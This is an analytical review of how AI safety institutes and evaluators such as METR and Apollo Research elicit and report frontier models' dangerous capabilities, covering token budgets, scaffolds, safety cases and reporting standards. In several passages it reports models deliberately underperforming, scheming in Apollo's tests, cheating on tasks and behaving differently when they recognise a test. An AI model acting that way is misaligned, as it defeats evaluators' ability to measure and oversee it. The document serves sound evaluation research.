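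Even a sound score is a lower bound only for tasks like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a system that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from a standard set. A model may do better on real tasks because it can take routes that nobody tested, or worse because, for instance, someone is defending the network. A score from a model tested without safeguards is also a lower bound only for attackers who can get around those safeguards.

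### Bad luck and missing elicitation

More runs reduce the effect of chance on a test score, but they don't fix a poor set-up. Suppose an agent fails a task in all 20 of its runs. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. So at 95% confidence, the agent's success rate could be as high as about 14%.

More failed runs would lower this limit, but the limit applies only to the set-up the evaluator used. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory flaw) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold from a research effort called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. Thousands more runs with the original set-up would have measured the 5% very precisely without revealing that the model could reach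 71%.

Error bars have the same limitation. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI calculated theirs from the variation between tasks, and warned that the bars don't reflect how much the results might change with a different agent.

### Runs that stop at the budget limit

When an agent runs out of tokens before it solves a task, evaluators usually record a failure. Statisticians would call the run a censored observation. When a medical study ends while some patients are still alive, the researchers know only that these patients survived at least that long. Likewise, an evaluator who stops a run at 10 million tokens learns only that the agent needed more than 10 million, if it could solve the task at all.

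Suppose four of ten runs succeed, one ends with a wrong answer and five hit the limit of 10 million tokens. The success rate is 40% with that budget, but it could have been anywhere from 40% to 90% with an unlimited one. If all six unsuccessful runs had instead ended with wrong answers, extra tokens would have made no difference. Evaluators should therefore report how many runs hit the token limit.

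When runs have different token caps, counting every unfinished run as a failure gives a misleading average. Suppose ten runs stop at 2.5 million tokens, and two of them succeed. Another ten can continue to 10 million. Two succeed within the first 2.5 million, and three of the remaining eight succeed later. The overall success rate is 7 out of 20, or 35%, but eight of the 13 failures were stopped at 2.5 million tokens.

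The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for this problem, multiplies the share of all runs still unsolved at 2.5 million tokens (16/20) by the share of the continuing runs that stayed unsolved (5/8). The product is 50% unsolved, so the estimated success rate at 10 million tokens is also 50%.

Extending the estimate beyond the longest cap requires assuming how the curve continues, and the longest cap may be far too short. AISI cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which agents rebuild existing software from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on this test to make progress that earlier models could not.

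### How AISI's wording changed

In August 2024, AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* said that existing models lacked the abilities required for some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, "so arguments based on capabilities evaluations suffice". By October, AISI was admitting that it was far from eliciting models' full capabilities.

In the hacking section of the o1 report that December, AISI wrote that it was "not able to provide an assessment of the ceiling of capabilities for o1", partly because it lacked time.

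A year later, AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it might be underestimating the upper limit of models' capabilities, particularly where someone is trying to misuse a model. It often had no access to fine-tuning, did not maximise test-time compute and did not always build scaffolds for particular models. These were general features of AISI's testing, so the caution applied beyond one rushed exercise.

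The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes the eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks as "an estimated upper bound", which would mean that progress was at least that fast. Lower-bound scores don't establish this, because they may understate an old model's ability by more than a new one's. Suppose an old model scores 20% but could have reached 50%, and a new one scores 50% but could have reached 60%. The measured gain is 30 points, but the real gain is 10. AISI later estimated shorter doubling times using new measurements.

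In July 2026, AISI wrote that if a model's score is still rising with compute when the test stops, the score is "a lower bound, not the ceiling". Readers can therefore check whether the curve was still rising at the end of the test. A flat curve shows only that this particular agent has stopped gaining from more tokens. A better agent might still score higher, so a flat curve doesn't establish a ceiling.

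### A safety case that needs an upper bound

To argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, a developer needs an upper bound on its capability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a paper from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out how a developer could make this argument about hacking.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers use safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. The "inability" argument is that a system could not cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. According to AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, evaluators implicitly make this argument whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

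The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer claims that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides attacks into known kinds and new kinds. Nobody can test for new kinds in advance, so the developer relies on monitoring and a plan to take the system offline.
2. For known kinds, the developer describes specific risks, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests at least the easiest dangerous attacks, on the reasoning that a model that fails at these is unlikely to manage harder ones.
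3. The developer chooses capture-the-flag tasks to stand in for the attack and sets a threshold. The model must not enable the non-expert to perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice.
4. The developer runs the tests and shows that the scores are below the threshold.
5. The developer argues that the tests brought out as much of the model's ability as the risk requires. Without this step, a low score would not be an upper bound.

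Goemans and colleagues say a test might miss an ability because evaluators didn't try hard enough to elicit it or because the model held back on purpose. The effort required depends on the attacker. For the most demanding cases, evaluators should refine the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning on development tasks until spurious failures stop and the gains shrink. They should also follow public leaderboards to find better methods, and have independent reviewers check their documentation and transcripts.

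This may still not be enough, because some attackers keep their methods secret and a state may have private data for fine-tuning. Goemans and colleagues suggest handling both problems with "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds", in effect a safety margin. Suppose an apprentice would score 40% on the tasks. If better elicitation could add at most 25 points, a model that scores below 15% is safe. But they don't explain how to estimate that maximum gain, and AISI's summary leaves the choice of thresholds open.

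The fifth step is the weakest part of the argument. It needs an estimate of the most that elicitation could add, but the evidence comes from methods that evaluators already know. Shrinking gains from those methods don't rule out a large gain from a new one, as Project Naptime's scaffold showed. The template also gives no evidence for the assumption that lack of effort and deliberate underperformance are the only causes of a missed ability.

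An attacker may also use more compute than the evaluator did. In the template, the non-expert attacker has a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks. In AISI's 2026 cyber tests, a run capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so this attacker could afford about 100 runs. If the model succeeds in 1% of runs, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success, while an evaluator who makes only ten runs would probably see none.

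Testing only the easiest attacks is also probably not enough, because a model might fail at an attack that experts consider easy and succeed at one they consider hard. In October 2024, AISI reported that performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, and that a low score in one area was not enough to judge the others.

Small doubts about each part of a safety case also add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined a small part of the template, made up of seven components, about detecting new kinds of attack and taking the system offline. If all seven components must hold and they fail independently, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in that part of the template (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95).

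Barrett and colleagues also asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, each playing an expert, to estimate how likely various objections to the template were to hold. The average estimate was 73% for the objection that attackers may have better data for fine-tuning. A small model's guesses are poor evidence here, but if each component needs 99.3% confidence, even a 1% chance that an objection holds is too high.

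AISI thought the template gave a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but said that confidence in it should fall as scores approach the threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had earlier sketched an inability argument with a stronger caveat, that it might not be sound even for near-term systems. By 2026, the leading models were solving expert-level hacking tasks, so their developers could no longer rely on inability and had to argue that safeguards or restricted access kept the risk acceptable.

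### Whether a lower bound can guide decisions

Barnett and Thiergart object that protective measures must allow for more capability than a test has demonstrated, but nobody can be certain how much more. Suppose a model scores 15% and becomes dangerous at 40%. That score is compatible with a real capability of 20%, which would make the model safe to release, and with one of 60%, which would make it unsafe.

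The objection is much weaker when the score is above the threshold. If a model scores 45% in a sound test, the developer needs protective measures whether the model's real capability is 45% or 90%, although how strong they should be still depends on the real figure. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can be used this way, to mark the latest point at which someone must act.

For misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of a model than attackers can, not find everything it could do. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle if evaluators have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to fine-tuning. AISI often lacked that access, at least until late 2025. With open-weight models, attackers can do the same fine-tuning as evaluators. Getting more out of a model than attackers can is also not enough when a misaligned model acts on its own, since it might use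 abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

Evaluators can also try to estimate how far a score falls below what the model can do. AISI tests models at several compute budgets and is developing ways to forecast the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. It also thinks elicitation experiments may help predict future capabilities. Evaluators can use these methods to estimate how much a model gains from more compute or a known technique, but not how much it would gain from a technique nobody has invented yet.

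Past results could help evaluators decide how much margin to add to a score. Suppose an evaluator retests 19 older models a year after their release, using the best methods then available, and the largest gain is 25 points. If a new model is comparable to those 19, it has a 1 in 20 chance of gaining more than any of them did, so a 25-point margin would be enough about 95% of the time. But newer models have gained more from large token budgets than older ones, so the margin would probably have to be wider.

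## Comparison with METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators

In 2024 METR published elicitation guidelines that already included a safety margin. Under these guidelines, evaluators project what a model could do with more elicitation, scale or time, and state that they don't expect the projection to fall far short of what the model could actually do. METR called its recommendations reasoned guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way. The recommendations are still more specific than AISI's 2025 checklist about what to do when a run fails.

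### METR's written standard

An evaluation under the guidelines goes roughly like this:

1. Evaluators fine-tune the model at least enough for it to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available.
2. They run it on development tasks, read the failures and work on the main causes.
3. They stop once no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major type of failure. They can also stop after dealing with the top five causes if new ones keep appearing.
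4. They run the separate test tasks. When they find a spurious failure, they fix it and run the task again, patch it and continue from there, or count the run as a success.
5. They write a report explaining each test run that fell short of the best score, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

METR sorts agent failures into spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs. A refusal is spurious, because a little fine-tuning would probably remove it. Faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept is a real failure, with no obvious fix. Running out of tokens because the agent checks every step so carefully is a trade-off, because telling the agent to hurry would help on this task but might hurt its performance on others.

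METR's shortcut of counting spurious failures as successes is quick, but it can make a score too high. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, refuses in 20 and genuinely fails in 40. The shortcut gives a score of 60%. If the agent would have succeeded as often in the refused runs as in the others, the true figure is 50%. The shortcut is reasonable for a cautious estimate of risk, but the result is no longer a lower bound.

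METR's guidelines require evaluators to get round refusals and run the tasks again, or count those runs as successes. AISI's checklist has no such rule. When one model kept refusing in AISI's 2025 transcript study, AISI left open what the model could have done.

METR also proposes checks on the evaluators. A third party can read the transcripts to see whether the evaluators handled failures properly, and another team can try to beat their score. Evaluators can also test their method on a "password-locked" model, which shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password. AISI's published checklist includes no outside review, but it sets stricter requirements for experimental design than METR does.

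### How METR tests models now

METR's best-known tests measure time horizons, mostly on software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks and about eight runs per task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. Staff choose a scaffold for each new model on a small development set and fix spurious failures. They then run each test task six times, look for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens. The process takes at least one to two weeks, about as long as the "standard" level of testing in AISI's 2024 pilot.

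This is less than METR recommends in its guidelines. The description doesn't mention fine-tuning, and staff review the runs that a search flagged for cheating rather than explain every failure. A full evaluation has about 1,000 runs. If 400 failed and each transcript took 15 minutes to read, reading them all would take 100 hours.

The table compares what AISI and METR recommend with what they do.

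| | AISI's advice | AISI's practice | METR's 2024 guidelines | METR's practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Public and "helpful only" versions | Voluntary; can switch off built-in filters by 2026 | Enough access to fine-tune | Public models; some inside information under confidentiality agreements |
| Fine-tuning | Asked for access in 2024; not among the 2025 checklist's examples | Often no access, at least until late 2025 | At least basic fine-tuning | Not in its described procedure |
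| Scaffold work per model | Fix egregious failures, try every useful prompt | Often one ReAct agent, not always adapted | Best available scaffold | Picks a scaffold on development tasks |
| Token budget | Report a range of budgets | 2.5 million to 100 million in cyber tests | Fix limits that wrongly end a run | 8 or 16 million in a 2026 comparison |
| Runs per task | No fixed number | Usually ten, sometimes five | No fixed number | Eight in 2025, six in 2026 |
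| Review of failures | Use several methods, publish the findings | Samples and automated searches | Explain every imperfect test run | Flagged runs and suspicious results |
| Margin for missed ability | Conservative thresholds in its safety case template | Warns of underestimates without giving a figure | Declare that any margin is sufficient | Error bars, with no separate margin for elicitation |
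| Published detail | State limits on tokens, turns, time and cost | Varies between reports | Results, red flags and reasons for failure | Public data and code; developers can restrict some text |

METR has more long tasks than AISI, but few reliable human completion times for them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded its task suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. AISI's hacking set has six tasks of that length, with only a few human completion times. METR warns that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

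Small analysis choices also matter more as models come to solve nearly all the tasks. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its curve fitting cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Poor elicitation is harder to spot on tasks that require judgement than on AISI's hacking challenges, where a flag is either right or wrong. An agent also can't easily benefit from extra attempts if it can't tell which one was good.

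### What developers let METR publish

METR sometimes gets more inside information than a public test would provide, but this can come with restrictions. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) handled this better. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. But METR had kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, although they still can't check the conclusions.

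AISI also withholds details, in its case to prevent manipulation of the results. With a table like METR's, AISI could list the kinds of elicitation it tried while keeping the prompts and tasks private.

### What a different scaffold did for the o1 models

In late 2024, US AISI, UK AISI and METR all had difficulty testing OpenAI's o1 family because the models reasoned well but used tools badly. The two institutes made small repairs to their ReAct loop, while METR changed the scaffold.

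The clearest evidence of what this did comes from METR's tests of o1-preview, the version released before o1. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) summarises them. The o1 models METR tested struggled with tools and responded poorly to feedback in a basic scaffold. They performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested, when a scaffold used them as advisers to other agents. METR still said it could not confidently put an upper bound on their abilities.

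For o1 itself, METR used a scaffold called Triframe. Kwa and colleagues explain that before each action the model writes a plan and proposes six possible commands, three that are based on the plan and three that are not. The model then scores each command twice, and the scaffold executes the one with the highest average score. Bad tool calls are less likely to be executed because the model can reject them first.

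AISI's ReAct loop had no such filter, and o1 scored 17 points below Sonnet on software engineering. METR's experience with o1-preview makes it more likely that the scaffold caused part of this gap. It doesn't show how much, because METR used different tasks and a different version of the model. Triframe also uses far more compute per action than a ReAct loop, so any gain it brings may come partly from the extra compute.

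Kwa and colleagues report a 50% time horizon of about 39 minutes for o1 in Triframe, but no result for a simpler scaffold to compare it with. They also tested models on six real programming issues from METR's own code. Their average scores for each issue work out to 29% overall for o1 in Triframe and 24% for the upgraded Sonnet in a simpler scaffold. Both models scored only on the same two issues, so they performed about equally well.

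Even Triframe may not have brought out everything o1 could do. Kwa and colleagues read 32 of its failed runs and found that in 16 it had abandoned the task early, submitting nonsense or not checking its answer. Under METR's guidelines, an unchecked answer counts as a spurious failure if plenty of tokens remain. Some of these runs might have succeeded if o1 had been reminded of its remaining token budget. But o1's failures were on harder tasks than an older model's, so it may also have given up because it was stuck.

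### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each

METR has continued to choose scaffolds by model. In preliminary results, GPT-5 did better with Triframe and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct (METR, 2026). If METR had used ReAct for both, it would have underestimated GPT-5 and might have attributed the gap between the models to ability. But METR's trend line mixes scaffolds, so some of the progress it shows could come from better scaffolds for newer models.

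When METR moved from its old evaluation software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect, it tested how much the change mattered. For "Time Horizon 1.1", it ran five models on the original tasks in both. The two set-ups also differed in their scaffolds and prompts.

| Model | 50% horizon in Vivaria | 50% horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
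| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria when METR compared results task by task. If the software made no difference and each of the five comparisons had a 5% chance of a false alarm, two or more would be significant only about 2% of the time. METR reasonably concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. On the expanded set of tasks, however, each model's time horizon was nearly identical between the two pieces of software, at 116 and 119 minutes for o3. Changing the tasks also affected METR's overall trend more than changing the software did.

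METR's move to Inspect makes its results easier to compare with AISI's, but a fault in Inspect could now affect both evaluators. METR also runs some models in other scaffolds, which gives it a way to notice such a fault.

Those comparisons can miss moderate differences, though. In METR's test of the developers' own agents, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resampled results with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. METR's interval for the time horizon of a single model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, ran from 75 to 350 minutes, almost a factor of five. With that much uncertainty, a comparison could easily fail to detect a scaffold that lengthened the horizon by a third.

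METR's transcripts also show why an agent built for customers can do badly in a test. GPT-5 in Codex kept offering to do more work "if you want", although there was no user to reply. Claude Code users often check in on the agent, whereas METR's agents work alone. METR thought that telling Codex and Claude Code not to give up early could moderately improve their performance, so its comparison may understate what they can do.

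### Tokens, turns and very long runs

AISI found large gains from bigger token budgets on hacking tasks, while METR has found little gain on software tasks. METR gave 8 million tokens to Opus 4.5 and 16 million to GPT-5. When the performance curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, METR ran it again with 32 million tokens, and the model's time horizon barely changed.

These findings don't conflict, since AISI's study of seven benchmarks found a similar contrast between SWE-Bench Pro and the capture-the-flag tasks. METR's null result covers one model in one scaffold, so it doesn't establish that 8 million tokens would be enough for a newer model. AISI's data on METR's tasks show that longer software tasks need more tokens too, and METR has since added much longer tasks.

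METR plots the same kind of curve as AISI, and it has the same weakness if agents know their budgets. METR told the coding agents how many tokens they had left, and worried that an agent running low might "panic" and submit much of its work near the end.

METR has also considered reversing the comparison by fixing a target score and finding the smallest budget that reaches it. If one model reaches 60% with 5 million tokens and another needs 20 million, the first is four times as efficient at that level. The measure has no finite value for a model that never reaches the target, so it is awkward to use for dangerous abilities that only the newest models have.

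In its joint study with AISI, Irregular limited each attempt to 1,000 turns instead of limiting tokens. Turns are easy to count, but the same number of turns can involve very different amounts of computing. Over 1,000 turns, an agent processes about 50 million tokens if the conversation averages 50,000 tokens in length, and about 100 million if it averages 100,000. This is a reason to publish both turn and token budgets.

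Irregular's published trend on its private tasks is also hard to interpret. Each point averages the best models of the time, so the trend can't show how much any one model improved. Irregular keeps its test designs private and publishes only aggregate results to stop the tasks from leaking into training data, but this means readers can't check whether failures were spurious.

Epoch AI has used the largest token budgets, with runs of up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, its test of rebuilding software from scratch. This is ten times AISI's limit on The Last Ones. AISI paid about $85 per 100 million tokens for Opus runs on that cyber range. At that price, a billion-token run would cost about $850, and ten runs of each of ten tasks would cost about $85,000 per model. An evaluator could spend much less by making only one or two very long runs of each task, which would be enough to show that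 a model can complete it, but not how reliably.

### Elicitation in tests for scheming

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or secretly work against their instructions. In *We need a Science of Evals* (2024), it argued that evaluation was an immature field and that evaluators could not yet say with much confidence what a result implied, partly because small changes to a prompt can change a score substantially. AISI's 2025 checklist addresses some of these weaknesses through baselines, pilot studies and separate test tasks.

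Apollo's researchers have also tried to quantify the effect of elicitation. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) predicted that, by the start of 2026, agents with low elicitation would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified and the best available agents would solve 87%. In the survey of agent design, a deliberately minimal scaffold with a Claude Opus model scored over 70%, well above the low-elicitation forecast.

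When evaluators elicit hacking ability, any prompt that helps the model succeed is useful, but in a test of scheming, a prompt that pushes the model towards deception may create the behaviour they want to measure. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo therefore varied how strongly they told models to pursue a goal. They let the models discover that the goal conflicted with what their developers wanted, and in some tests told them to pursue it at all costs. Some models still schemed in some tests without that instruction.

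A strong push can show that a model is able to scheme, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the model would do so in normal use. Suppose a model schemes in 20% of runs with a particular prompt and never without it. If one conversation in 1,000 includes a prompt like that, the model would scheme in one conversation in 5,000. Reporting only the 20% would be misleading, although a rate of one in 5,000 could still be serious for a widely used model.

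AISI took the gentler approach in its 2026 cheating study by not prompting the models to cheat. It could therefore reasonably treat the cheating rates as evidence of the models' tendencies under those test conditions. With maximum elicitation, the rates would have been closer to a measure of what the models could be made to do.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. This matters for capability evaluations mainly if a model holds back or refuses, but it can undermine the whole result of a scheming evaluation, because a model that hides its intentions has a reason to behave well when observed. AISI encountered this problem when it tested Anthropic's newer models in simulations.

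### Guidance from CAISI and the international network

NIST AI 800-2, a guide from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, covers the automated evaluation of language models, including agents. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, relies heavily on it. NIST calls elicitation "performance optimisation", and the network takes three principles from its guide: comparability, resemblance to real use and control of costs.

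The network's advice on comparability helps with a question AISI left open in 2024, whether to tune the set-up for each model. The network says evaluators should always grade models the same way. They can keep prompts and settings fixed to compare models under the same conditions, or tune them for each model to find the most it can do. AISI's capped time horizons suit the first purpose, and its large-budget range tests suit the second. The advice doesn't help an evaluator who wants to compare models at their best.

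The document does not cover agent scaffolds, but it cites AISI's 2025 post and AISI's post on token budgets for elicitation experiments.

The network's rule of thumb for dividing items between tuning and testing would work badly for small sets of agent tasks. It suggests using 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, plus a handful for first experiments. With the 71 capture-the-flag tasks in AISI's transcript study, that would leave 14 to 21 test tasks. If a model always solved half of the tasks and never solved the rest, the standard error would be about 11 to 13 percentage points, compared with 6 for the full set. The network notes that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage. An evaluator with few tasks would do better to tune on a separate public set, if it is similar enough, and keep the private tasks for the test.

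The network also recommends switching off internet access where it isn't essential, to prevent cheating. AISI's cyber-range incident happened the same month, in a test with open internet access, although AISI already used finer controls elsewhere.

CAISI goes further than the network's general advice on reviewing failures by showing its reviewer models the intended solution when one is available. The way a developer hosts a model can limit CAISI's tests, as happened with Kimi K3.

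### Judging AISI's reports by STREAM

In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set a more demanding standard for what a report on a dangerous-capability test should disclose, after consulting 23 experts. They wrote it for chemical and biological tests but expected it to extend easily to hacking. Each item has a minimum level and a higher level that earns full credit.

For elicitation, a report must identify the model versions tested, the safeguards in place and the methods used to elicit the model's capabilities. Full credit requires much more detail, including how evaluators designed the prompts, the sampling settings and the token or time limits. The standard also calls for the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and results under other test conditions. The score reflects only the quality of the reporting, so a badly run test could still get full marks.

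AISI's reports would do unevenly:

- Its 2026 posts on Claude Mythos Preview give token caps, which McFadyen and colleagues could not find for the hacking tests in its 2024 reports.
- The Kimi K3 assessment leaves out the names of the US models.
- AISI gives no scores for its comparison of its standard agents with Claude Code, whereas METR published how often each agent won in its resampled results.
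- AISI doesn't state how much its cheating monitor missed. STREAM asks for the level of agreement when a model does the grading, and the same figure would be useful here.

AISI left the token caps out of those reports, which falls short of its later advice to other evaluators, but it had not yet measured how much budgets matter. Leaving out the scores and miss rate is harder to excuse, since publishing them would reveal little about the tasks.

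STREAM also gives a reason to test more than the "helpful only" version that AISI asks developers for. In two biological and chemical tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without. STREAM suggests that training a model not to refuse may sometimes damage its performance, so an evaluator who tested only the "helpful only" version could underestimate the model.

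When details of a dangerous-capability test could help attackers, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include its statement in the report. AISI could do the same with its own tests. It is already sharing transcripts from the July 2026 incident with METR for independent review. METR could also review the elicitation in one of AISI's capability tests by reading the failed runs and trying to get a higher score.
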